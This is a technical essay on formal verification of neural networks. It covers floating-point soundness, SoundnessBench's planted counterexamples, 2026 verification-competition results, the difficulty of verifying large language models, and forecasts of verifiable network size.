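The gap is still open. One approach applies general software verifiers to the network's program code, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents the first rigorous study of this approach. It notes that these tools do not scale well to large networks, whereas specialised verifiers that assume ideal arithmetic can handle more than a million neurons for some properties. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point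 Execution* (2026) addresses the floating-point problem for guarantees based on a limit to how fast a network's output can change.

### Planting counterexamples to catch bugs

Programming errors can do more damage than rounding, and they are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to a hard instance. If one verifier reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, people accept the claim. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to contain known counterexamples.

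Each network sorts random points into two classes. For ten of its 20 examples, the network was trained to misclassify a random point near the edge of the allowed region. This training stopped increasing the wrong class's lead once it reached 0.01, because a larger lead made the counterexample easier to find. At the same time, the network was trained to resist attacks around all 20 examples.

These two aims conflict, and training against one attack can undo the resistance to an earlier one. The training therefore used up to 300 recent attacks on each example instead of only the latest. With only the latest attack, no planted counterexample stayed hidden. Finally, the researchers ran much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted counterexample these attacks found. This left 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks.

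The surviving counterexamples lie in very small regions. Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from them to the nearest correctly classified point on two networks. It averaged less than 0.001, although each input could vary by 0.2 or 0.5.

They then ran four verifiers, and three of them "proved" false properties:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when splitting on neurons, each "proved" all ten false properties of two networks with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. Both tools used a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the averaging windows never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers fixed the error.
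- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 19 of 20 false properties of two small vision transformers and all ten of a network with a smooth nonlinear function. Its developers suspected the interaction with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but the exact cause remained unknown.

PyRAT, the fourth verifier, and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, but neither supported the transformers. No tool failed on the plain fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, which account for most of the size records. The pooling error also shows that agreement between tools is weak evidence when they share code.

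Passing SoundnessBench is weak evidence too. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making them discard some of the new subproblems at random. On four test networks, the tools produced no false claims until they discarded at least 38% of the new subproblems. When the researchers instead shrank the bounds, false claims appeared only after a reduction of at least 26%, which is far larger than rounding errors.

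### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The competition needs a valid counterexample to penalise a wrong "proved" answer, but rounding makes validity hard to define. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by a small tolerance. This tolerance relaxed the property being checked, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the relaxed one.

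Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, which requires a counterexample's input to meet the input constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input, using a fixed software version and an ordinary processor, and check the result against the output constraints. If these hold exactly, the counterexample is correct and can be used to penalise tools that reported a proof. If they hold only to within 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against other tools. On a borderline instance, a tool that reports a counterexample and one that reports a proof can therefore both score.

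The reference run itself uses floating-point arithmetic. For the neuron that adds 100,000,000 and subtracts it again, a left-to-right reference run would output 0, and a verifier that had correctly proved the property for real numbers would lose 150 points.

The table covers the regular track. The penalties combine wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples. The last column gives proofs, counterexamples and penalties on that year's SoundnessBench, which had 60 instances.

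| Tool | Accepted answers | Penalties | SoundnessBench | SoundnessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 14 / 45 / 1 | 83.0 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 | 14 / 39 / 0 | 100 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 | 14 / 7 / 0 | 39.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 14 / 13 / 8 | 0 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 | – | – |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 | – | – |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 14 / 0 / 0 | 26.4 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 | 0 / 14 / 0 | 26.4 |
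| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | – | – |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 11 / 0 / 0 | 20.8 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | – | – |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | – | – |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | – | – |

Kaulen and colleagues report that every SoundnessBench instance in 2025 had a counterexample, so any "proved" answer pointed to a bug. The 2026 edition mixed true and false properties. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark. Their verifier decided six more instances than Vibecheck but lost first place because of its only penalty of the year. Vibecheck's developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

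A penalty does not always mean a false proof. Agate's developer attributes the tool's poor result partly to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. A single benchmark of sentence classifiers accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties and 54 of nnenum's 58.

A tool with few penalties can also have unreliable proofs. SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as high-confidence but unsound. The competition still credited it with 204 proofs because nobody refuted them.

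### The disputed transformer result

ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances of the vision-transformer benchmark. α,β-CROWN came next with 123, and no tool found a counterexample to any of the 200. If ACT's proofs are correct, the benchmark has no undecided properties left.

The competition could not test this claim because the benchmark leaves out images with known counterexamples. A program that always answered "proved" would probably also have scored 200. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for all instances of a vision-transformer benchmark, and the result later turned out to be unsound.

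ACT's other results make its lead surprising. On the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, it proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT has no SoundnessBench results, and it received seven penalties on a benchmark of distorted digits, all on properties that have counterexamples. These penalties could be for false proofs or invalid counterexamples. ACT certainly produced invalid counterexamples on ACAS Xu, where at least two of its three penalties were for properties that other tools had proved.

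In ACT's favour, its developers describe a built-in check that compares sample runs of the network with the computed bounds. The check can expose a wrong bound but cannot show that all the bounds are right. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent check of the 200 answers, so the result remains unresolved. A single counterexample would refute it. Running ACT on transformers with planted counterexamples would be a quick test, but a pass would not prove the 200 answers correct.

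### Safer arithmetic and checkable proofs

Jia and Rinard conclude that a reliable verifier must model floating-point arithmetic accurately or conservatively. A conservative verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For the neuron with the large numbers, x + 100,000,000 then lies between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, and the final sum lies between 0 and 8. This range includes both the exact result and the rounded one, so the verifier returns "unknown" instead of a false proof. The bounds must follow the order of additions that the network uses, because adding the large numbers first would give a range of 0.6 to 1.

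PyRAT's developers state that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they don't extend this claim to graphics cards, which PyRAT also uses for large networks. α,β-CROWN has an option to compute in 64-bit numbers, which makes rounding errors far smaller but does not remove them. A 64-bit result also does not show how the network behaves when it runs in 32-bit numbers.

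Bugs call for a different remedy. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "proved" answer needs a certificate. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains the usual form, a tree that copies the verifier's splits, with a list of multipliers for each final case. For the tent and the property y ≤ 1.5, the split at x = 0 leaves two cases. In the case x ≥ 0, a violation would have to satisfy three constraints:

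- y + x/2 ≤ 1
- −x ≤ 0
- −y < −1.5

Multiplying them by 1, 1/2 and 1 and adding the results gives 0 < −0.5, which is impossible. The same multipliers work in the other case. A checker only has to confirm that the constraints follow from the network and the split, then repeat this arithmetic, which it can do in exact fractions. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose its splits or found the multipliers.

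Marabou can produce such proofs for networks with several piecewise linear functions. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the checker is part of Marabou itself, and an external checker should ideally be formally proven sound. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first such checker for neural network verification. Mature verifiers, by contrast, are so complex that proving an entire one correct would be nearly infeasible.

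No clear size record exists for checkable proofs. The competition does not require them, although Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a long-term goal, so its VGG-16 results count without proofs. Proofs can also be very large. On the Base network, β-CROWN's 208,000 subproblems per property include about 104,000 final cases. Each case could need up to three multipliers for each of some 3,200 ReLUs, so a full proof could contain a billion numbers, or 8 GB at eight bytes each. The proof for a much larger network might be smaller if the property needs no splits.

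*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes to prove the property on a smaller, simplified network instead of the original. A second proof shows that the simplified network covers everything the original can do. Any verifier can search for a suitable simplification, and the program generates a proof only after the search succeeds.

A checked proof in exact arithmetic applies only to the ideal network. For the neuron with the large numbers, the proof that its output exceeds 0.5 would pass every check, even though a computer that adds from left to right would output 0.

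## How far are the largest AI models from being exactly verified?

A verifier needs a network's weights, which the companies with the strongest AI models do not release. Mistral Large 4, a language model from the Paris company Mistral, is a useful comparison because its size and weights are both public. It has a trillion parameters, and Mistral released its weights in late October 2026 (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). The model has about 7,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the largest transformer in the 2026 vision-transformer benchmark.

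Neither ratio measures how hard the model would be to verify. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, puts its active parameters at 49 billion, so it uses only about 5% of its weights at a time. That is still 355 times as many parameters as VGG-16 has. But which weights the model uses depends on the input. If all the allowed inputs use the same weights, a verifier can ignore the other 95%. Otherwise, the verifier has to work through every selection of weights that can occur.

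The difficulty of verifying a model depends far more on the property than on either count. If the property concerns a single prompt, running the model once is enough to check it, however many parameters the model has. An example is the property that the model's most likely next word after "The capital of France is" is "Paris".

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the number of possible prompts of a given length is finite. A program can therefore check some properties that cover many prompts by trying every one. For example, if ten words in a sentence of 20 one-token words have four permitted synonyms each, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible sentences. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so a computer that performs 10^15 operations per second could try them all on Mistral Large 4 in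 about five hours. If all 20 words had four synonyms, the same computer would need about 6,000 years. For larger sets of prompts, a verifier has to use bounds to handle many inputs at once.

Memory is an easier problem. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB, which would fill more than 80 of the 24 GB graphics cards used in the competition. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that splitting a network's weights across two cards gave exactly the same bounds as using one, and cut peak memory per card by 34% to 39% on wide networks. It also reports that the adjustable slopes, not the weights, take up the most memory during branch and bound. More hardware would help with both, but it would not tighten the bounds.

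### What changes in a language model

Language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and pass these lists through a stack of blocks. Every block contains a feedforward network, much like those verifiers already handle, and an attention layer, which lets each token use information from the others. For a pair of tokens, the attention layer multiplies numbers computed from one token (its query) by numbers computed from the other (its key) and adds the products to get a score.

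An ordinary layer multiplies varying values by fixed weights, which keeps everything linear. In attention, both factors vary. Suppose q and k can each be anything from −1 to 1. Two planes lie on or above the product everywhere in that square:

- qk ≤ 1 + q − k
- qk ≤ 1 − q + k

At q = 1 and k = −1, the true product is −1. The second plane gives −1, but the first gives 3. At the opposite corner, the first plane is exact and the second is off by 4.

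The standard method for transformers always uses the same one of the two. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine them. The lower of the two planes at any point is

1 + q − k − ReLU(2(q − k))

and verifiers already know how to bound a ReLU. Replacing it with the line 2α(q − k), for any α from 0 to 1, gives the single plane 1 + (1 − 2α)(q − k). With α = 0 this is the first plane and with α = 1 the second, and a verifier can tune α by gradient methods just as it does for the ReLUs of an image classifier.

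A gap remains in the middle of the square, where the product is 0 and each of these planes gives 1. Halving the ranges of q and k cuts the largest gap to a quarter but creates four pieces to check instead of one. In GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each score is a sum of 64 products. Halving the ranges of all 128 factors once would produce 2^128 pieces, about 3 × 10^38, and the products would still not be linear in any of them.

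The attention layer then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately ignores the fact that they add up to 1. Suppose the bounds on three weights are 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.45, and 0.25 to 0.4. Using only these bounds, the verifier can't prove that the first weight is always larger than the second, because the first could be 0.4 and the second 0.45. But the first and third add up to at least 0.65, so the second can be at most 0.35. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a representation of sets that preserves the constraint on the sum through later steps.

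Layer normalisation, another common step, subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. This division is not piecewise linear either, because the standard deviation varies with the input. Before the final rescaling, none of the d normalised numbers can exceed √(d − 1) in size, which is about 28 for GPT-2, with its 768 numbers per token. This limit keeps bounds from growing indefinitely, but a range from −28 to 28 is usually far too wide to prove anything about the output.

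#### Depth

Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example of how bounds loosen from layer to layer. Two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and difference, and the next layer does the same with the results. The final outputs are exactly twice the original inputs, so they lie between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic tracks only the range of each number, which is −2 to 2 after the first layer, so it gives a final range of −4 to 4. Each further pair of layers doubles the error, and after 12 pairs the computed range is 4,096 times as wide as the true one.

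Bound propagation avoids the error in this example because it keeps track of how each number depends on the inputs. In a transformer, the products and softmax make that record less precise in every block. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove which token receives the most attention in a tiny four-layer transformer, with eight numbers per token, by passing sets through one layer after another. They proved 12.5% of these statements in the third layer and none in the fourth, although an attack program had failed to refute 95% and 80% of them, respectively. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues use adjustable bounds for the products in attention, and the advantage of this method over earlier ones grows with depth.

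#### Tokens and generated text

Bounds work on continuous regions, but text is discrete. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a common way to apply bounds to text. For each word, the method takes the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of the word and its synonyms, then combines these regions for the whole sentence. A proof for the combined region covers every sentence that the synonyms allow. But a counterexample may not correspond to any text, because most points in the region lie between words. A verifier that is complete for the region would therefore still not be complete for the sentences.

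*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead uses formal language theory to match types of transformer with simpler models of computation whose abilities are well understood. An automaton with a few states can describe infinitely many texts, so a property of the automaton can cover prompts of any length. This helps verify a trained model only if the automaton matches it closely enough.

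A chatbot also runs its model many times to produce one answer. In each run, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one and adds it to the text. In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every token a positive probability, so if the program picks at random from the whole vocabulary, any text can appear, and "the model never outputs this sentence" is false for every model. A useful property has to restrict how the program picks tokens or set a limit on a probability.

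Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep only a few of the most likely tokens at each step and check probabilistic properties of the texts that remain. With three tokens per step, there are 59,049 possible texts of ten tokens and about 3.5 billion of 20. The result holds for one starting text and leaves out every continuation that contains a less likely token.

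*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead seeks guaranteed limits on the probability of rare unsafe outputs. Earlier methods could estimate these probabilities but could not guarantee that the estimates were accurate. Even with a guaranteed limit of one in a billion, a model with a billion users might well produce the unsafe output.

### The largest transformers analysed so far

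The results reflect all of these obstacles. The table lists the largest transformers that researchers had analysed by 2026 with methods meant to give guarantees. Besides the works above, it includes *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which uses a solver to check explanations of what small parts of a transformer do.

| Work | Network | What the result covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Small text classifiers, including TinyBERT | Sentiment label stays the same under small changes to the embeddings of chosen words | Proven bounds, with false alarms |
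| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-tiny, 4.4 million parameters | Sentiment label stays the same when every embedding value changes by up to 0.002 | Sampling and a safety factor of 1.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Likeliest next token stays the same, for the same kind of change | Sampling and a safety factor of 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | First attention layer of GPT-2 | Which token receives the most attention | Proven bounds |
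| Ladner and Althoff | Single layers of models up to Llama 3.2 1B | A simpler stand-in for part of the model stays close to the original | Proven bounds, on a region built from sampled inputs |
| *Towards Verifiable Transformers* | A specially built circuit at the scale of GPT-2 | Correct closing of quotation marks on a declared set of prompts | Exact check by a solver |

None of these is an exact verification of a whole pretrained language model. Liu and colleagues tested their method on 1,400 robustness questions about ten models. It gave tighter bounds than the standard method on most of them but took somewhat longer. The method is incomplete, so it still produces false alarms.

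The GPT-2 result is by far the largest that concerns a whole network's output. Zhang and colleagues checked, for 50 texts, whether the most likely next token stays ahead of the other 50,256 in the vocabulary when every number in every embedding may change slightly. They compared the 20 most likely tokens directly and used a rougher bound for the rest. Their method certified 49 of the 50 texts at a radius of 0.0005, 46 at 0.001 and 20 at 0.002, and took about 22 seconds for each. At the same three radii, an attack program failed to change the most likely token for 50, 48 and 45 texts.

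These certificates are not proofs. The method replaces the network f with a linear approximation around the original input x₀, and the error of that approximation at radius ε is at most

ε × max ‖∇f(z) − ∇f(x₀)‖₁

where the maximum runs over all inputs z in the region. In words, the error depends on how much the network's slopes can change. Nobody can compute this maximum tightly for a transformer, so Zhang and colleagues computed the change at 30 sampled points, took the largest value and added a safety margin. For the rough bound on GPT-2's remaining tokens, they likewise measured how far the network's final internal state moved in 20 sampled runs and doubled the largest distance. A maximum over samples can be too low but never too high, and no theorem guarantees that doubling it is enough.

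With a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, the method certified two GPT-2 cases for which the attack program then found counterexamples. Raising the factor to 2 removed both errors but lowered the share of texts certified at the largest radius from 54% to 40%. The attacks then found no wrong certificate among 450 combinations of text and radius for BERT-tiny and GPT-2. But on GPT-2 these attacks used ten starts of 50 steps, far fewer than the attacks that missed the planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench.

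Zhang and colleagues call the method sound because a rigorous formula for the error exists and could replace the sampled value. But a certificate that uses the sampled value is not guaranteed to be sound, and the formula's bounds are too loose to be useful. On the tiny four-layer transformer, at a radius of 0.005, the formula bounded the error at 1.15 after one layer, 10.7 after two and 125 after three. The sampled values, with the safety factor, were 0.0046, 0.013 and 0.061. If the rigorous bound kept growing tenfold per layer, it would reach about a hundred billion after GPT-2's 12 layers.

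The certified region around a text is also too small to contain any other text. Zhang and colleagues calculate that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. For someone who types prompts, a certificate therefore adds nothing to a single run of GPT-2. The certificates cover small disturbances to the numbers inside the model, which may be useful for studying how it works.

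Their proven results for GPT-2's first layer serve that purpose. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads, units that each compute their own attention weights, as detecting repeated names. At a radius of 0.0005, one head provably kept its main target in all 60 test sentences, and the other did so in only one. Results for deeper layers again depend on sampling. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of such statements for the second layer and took about 45 minutes per text.

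Ladner and Althoff confine their proofs to one layer at a time. Researchers often explain a language model by training a simpler network to imitate part of it, whose individual neurons stand for recognisable topics. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the difference between the imitation and the original when the text changes. At one early layer of GPT-2, the difference stayed below 1 in every coordinate, about as much as the original values vary under the same changes. The bounds were larger at later layers. Retraining one imitation with verification in mind cut its proven bound by about 90%.

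Verifiers cannot yet carry the set of allowed sentences through the whole model, because they do not scale that far and the bounds become too loose on the way. The paper therefore starts at each layer from a region around sampled internal states. It proposes joining the layers by proving that every possible output of one block lies within the region assumed for the next, much as CoVeNN does for image classifiers. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the regions it can verify are still about five times too small for this.

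Better bounds might also show that the property is false. GPT-2's next-token prediction changes for 21% of the paraphrases that replace one word with a synonym. Each of these paraphrases is a counterexample to synonym robustness for the original sentence, and anyone can find it by running the model.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* comes closest to an exact result at this scale, but for a very narrow task. The solver uses exact fractions to compare a circuit with a symbolic rule for closing quotation marks, on a declared set of prompts and a few candidate tokens. The circuit belongs to a specially constructed version of GPT-2, so the proof does not describe how the original closes quotation marks. The rule has a known counterexample outside the declared set.

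### Which property to check

Even with unlimited computing power, it would still be unclear what to prove about a large language model. People mostly want language models to be harmless and honest, but there is no agreed formula over inputs and outputs that defines either property. The same instructions for growing bacteria may be harmless in a school laboratory and dangerous elsewhere, and a list of forbidden sentences would miss most of the ways to phrase them. Honesty is harder still to define, because it depends on whether an answer matches what the model internally represents as true.

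One could train a second network to score answers and define "harmful" as any score above some threshold. That definition is exact, and a verifier could in principle check the two networks together. But a proof would show only that the first network's answers never score above the threshold. If the second network wrongly gives low scores to a certain kind of harmful answer, the first network could produce such answers and still pass verification.

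Reading the model's internal state has a similar weakness. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, a safety check uses the topics that an imitation network detects in a request, and it blocks a sentence about growing a pathogen culture. After a slight rewording, the strongest topics concern workplace culture, and the check would let the request through. Ladner and Althoff also compared the 20 strongest topics at each layer of GPT-2 before and after replacing one word with a synonym. At the worst layer, only 27% of the topics that appeared in either list appeared in both.

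The best response to this problem is to verify narrower properties. Researchers have written exact properties for text models for years. The survey *NLP Verification* (2024) mentions the requirement that a model not become more confident when someone deletes words from its input. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) seeks fairness certificates by defining a set of unacceptable outputs and proving that none of the network's possible outputs fall within it. A model that satisfies such properties may still be harmful, but any violation is a definite fault that developers can fix.

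A verifier can also be applied to a small component instead of the large model. For example, a filter might check every request and block the dangerous ones before they reach the model. A proof that the filter blocks all the listed paraphrases of a request holds whatever the size of the model behind it. The sentence classifiers in the competition's safeNLP benchmark are small enough for this approach. But such a classifier usually takes as input a list of numbers that a much larger transformer has computed from the words, and a proof covers only a region of such lists. Whether a new paraphrase of a dangerous request falls inside that region depends on the larger transformer, which nobody has verified.

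## What follows if the trend is extended?

The aircraft networks Reluplex verified in 2017 had about 13,000 parameters each, and VGG-16, with 138 million, was added to the competition in 2022. Size therefore doubled 13.3 times in 60 months, or once every 4.5 months. Reaching a trillion parameters, the size of Mistral Large 4, would take another 12.8 doublings. At the same pace, exact verifiers would decide properties of such a model in about 2027.

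The trend line reaches about 225 billion parameters in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list VGG-16 as the largest network in the competition's benchmarks that year, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about 1,600.

### Other lines through the same records

The projection depends heavily on the choice of dates. Tran and colleagues had already decided properties of VGG-16 and the slightly larger VGG-19 in 2020, two years before the competition used VGG-16. Measured to 2020, the doubling time is only 2.7 months, and the trend would have reached a trillion parameters in 2023. Measured to 2026, with VGG-19 still the largest network, the doubling time is eight months, and the projected date moves to 2035.

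| Series | Parameters at the start and end | Doubling time | A trillion by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2022, VGG-16 in the competition | 13,000 to 138 million | 4.5 months | 2027 |
| 2017 to 2020, VGG-19 with ImageStars | 13,000 to 144 million | 2.7 months | 2023 |
| 2017 to 2026, no larger network since | 13,000 to 144 million | 8 months | 2035 |
| 2019 to 2026, small photographs, all pixels free | 4 million to 17 million | 40 months | About 2080 |
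| 2023 to 2026, vision-transformer benchmark | 76,000 to 76,000 | No growth | Never |

Taylor Johnson, who helps to organise the competition, similarly estimated in *Neural Network Verification for Robustness of Malware Classifiers* (2024) that the size of verifiable networks, counted in neurons, had grown about tenfold a year since 2017. His figure fits the period up to 2022 fairly well, since going from 300 ReLUs to VGG-16's 13.6 million is a factor of 8.5 a year. But by the time of his talk in June 2024, the average since 2017 had fallen below five, and by 2026 it was about three. His slides also mention "hundreds of millions of neurons", which presumably refers to parameters.

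Counting ReLUs leads to an even stranger forecast. In a language model with GPT-2's proportions that represents each token with d numbers, each block has about 12d² parameters and 4d feedforward neurons. With 100 blocks and a trillion parameters, d is about 29,000, which makes 11.5 million neurons for each token, fewer than VGG-16 has. By this measure, verifiers reached trillion-parameter models with one-token prompts in 2020, and the trend from 2017 to 2022 would have brought 1,000-token prompts within reach in about 2025. The count ignores the products and softmax in the attention layers, which cause much of the difficulty of verification.

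The number of unstable neurons would be a better measure, but there is barely enough data to fit a trend. The ACAS Xu networks have at most 300, and the residual network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had an average of 1,906. The ImageStar runs on VGG-16 needed few or no splits, so the largest of the three networks may have had the fewest unstable neurons. The competition results do not record the number.

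For small photographs in which every pixel may change, the table compares that residual network with the standard version of CNN-7, the design that Kaulen used in 2026. Its usual layer sizes imply about 17 million parameters. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, and the wider version of CNN-7 would give an earlier date. Verifiers also left some images undecided on both networks. If the series allowed any radius and any image size, it would also include VGG-16, because some VGG-16 properties let every input value change. The trend would then reach a trillion parameters in about 2044 instead of 2080.

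Transformers show no growth trend to extend, because the competition has used the same two small vision transformers since 2023. Setting aside ACT's disputed proofs, many of their properties are still undecided. The larger one would have to double in size 23.6 times to reach a trillion parameters. Even if transformers started growing now at the earlier pace set by VGG-16, they would not reach that size until 2035.

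These dates differ so much because the parameter record depends on which network someone chooses to test. VGG-16 was an existing, well-known classifier, and researchers made it manageable by choosing small sets of inputs. They did not have to verify networks of one million and ten million parameters first. Similarly, the record could jump to a trillion as soon as someone chose a sufficiently narrow property of Mistral Large 4, such as one about a single prompt. A forecast is meaningful only for a fixed kind of property, and there is no series of results yet for the properties that people would want to prove about a language model.

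### Faster hardware and easier networks

Each doubling of hardware speed lets a verifier check every on/off pattern of just one more unstable neuron in the same time. For β-CROWN on the Base network, using a million graphics cards instead of one would raise the number of unstable neurons it can check this way from 22 to about 42, even if coordinating the cards took no time.

More computing power lets verifiers decide some instances that would otherwise time out, and more memory lets them handle larger networks. But better bounds and better splits help more because they reduce the number of cases to check.

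Changing the networks is a more promising way to alter the trend. Johnson reports tests on three classifiers that sort malicious programs into families after turning each file's bytes into an image. All three were 98% or 99% accurate. When every pixel could change by up to 3/255, the verifier NNV took an average of 0.85 seconds per image on the simplest network, 82 seconds on the middle one and 710 seconds on the largest. It also proved robustness for 79% of the images on the simplest network and 67% on the largest.

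Choosing the simplest network therefore made verification about 800 times faster without reducing accuracy. Few tasks are likely to allow this. The speedup also depends on the tool. Another verifier, nnenum, took 3.7 seconds per image on the simplest network and 43 on the largest, only about 12 times as long. Johnson also notes that an altered image may not correspond to a working program.

He advises developers to use mostly ReLUs, keep the sequence of ReLU layers short and work with a verification team from the start. Language models don't fit the first two recommendations because they have attention layers and dozens of blocks.

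Certified training also makes networks easier to verify, but Kaulen's CIFAR-10 networks lost so much accuracy at the larger radius that a company would probably not accept a similar loss in a language model. But certified training could extend the limit for small networks with a narrow job, such as a controller or a filter, where a proof may be worth losing some accuracy.

### Vibecheck and AI labour

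The 2026 competition included a test of how much AI can speed up verifier development. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak published an account of the work that July, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI system write it.

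Vibecheck came second of 13 tools, close behind α,β-CROWN and well ahead of the rest.

| | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT (third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, regular track | 2,344.0 | 2,278.6 | 1,813.6 |
| Instances decided, of 3,373 | 3,164 | 3,108 | 2,679 |
| Proofs | 1,982 | 1,947 | 1,586 |
| Counterexamples | 1,182 | 1,161 | 1,093 |
| Score, extended track | 600.0 | 574.0 | 478.0 |

The top two in the regular track were 56 instances apart, less than 2% of the total. Vibecheck also had no penalties. The same laboratory's older verifier, nnenum, finished eleventh with 489.3 points, although it ran without a graphics card and entered about half as many benchmarks.

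Most of Vibecheck's parts are known methods: bound propagation with adjustable slopes, mixed-integer programming, star sets (the family that includes ImageStars), and zonotopes (symmetric shapes that a program can pass through a linear layer exactly). Its developers call one component, a branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards, "maybe new". Vibecheck therefore shows that two researchers with an AI coding tool can combine years of published methods into a leading verifier within months. Trying further ideas should now take much less work.

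Vibecheck doesn't show that the limit on network size has moved, because it competed on the same networks as the other tools and decided slightly fewer instances than the leader. To move the limit, AI systems would have to find better methods, not only implement known ones. They may well do so, since the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 were new, although they do not speed up verification. A good sign would be a proof for a kind of instance on which all earlier verifiers had timed out, together with a certificate that an independent program could check.

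### Why proofs about software don't carry over

AI labour has already changed the verification of ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the formal-methods company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

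People could not have written 180 million lines of proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert, a C compiler that was proved correct in 2005 with 42,000 lines of proof, which took about three person-years. At that pace, 180 million lines would take nearly 13,000 person-years. The comparison is rough, since machine-written proofs may be much longer than necessary. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude also wrote a complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

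The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), existing tests of this kind were automatically turned into formal statements, which Claude then proved for every input. A typical program had 18,000 processor instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction.

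EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 starting points in the libraries and inputs of less than 64 MB. An input near that limit has about 500 million bits, so the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. A prover can handle all of these, even though neural network verifiers struggle with a photograph of 3,072 numbers.

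Programs have a structure that a proof can follow. Suppose a loop copies a file into a block of memory, one byte at a time, and stops when the block is full. To prove that the current position never goes past the end of the block, a prover shows that this is true at the start, and that if it is true before a pass through the loop, it is still true afterwards. The same short argument covers a file of ten bytes and a file of 60 million. The prover can find this argument because the programmer wrote the stopping condition to keep the position within the block.

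The weights of a trained network contain no such stopping condition, at least none that anyone knows how to find in general. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2025), proof assistants, the programs in which people and AI systems write this kind of proof, cannot handle networks because the networks are massive and have no parts with a meaning of their own. Without meaningful parts, a prover cannot state useful facts about one part and combine them. It must use numerical bounds and splits instead, and the proof for one photograph usually doesn't help with the next.

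Writing the network as a program does not solve this. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight software verifiers on 912 problems with networks and network components written in C. The largest network among them has 170,000 parameters, about 1/800 the size of VGG-16.

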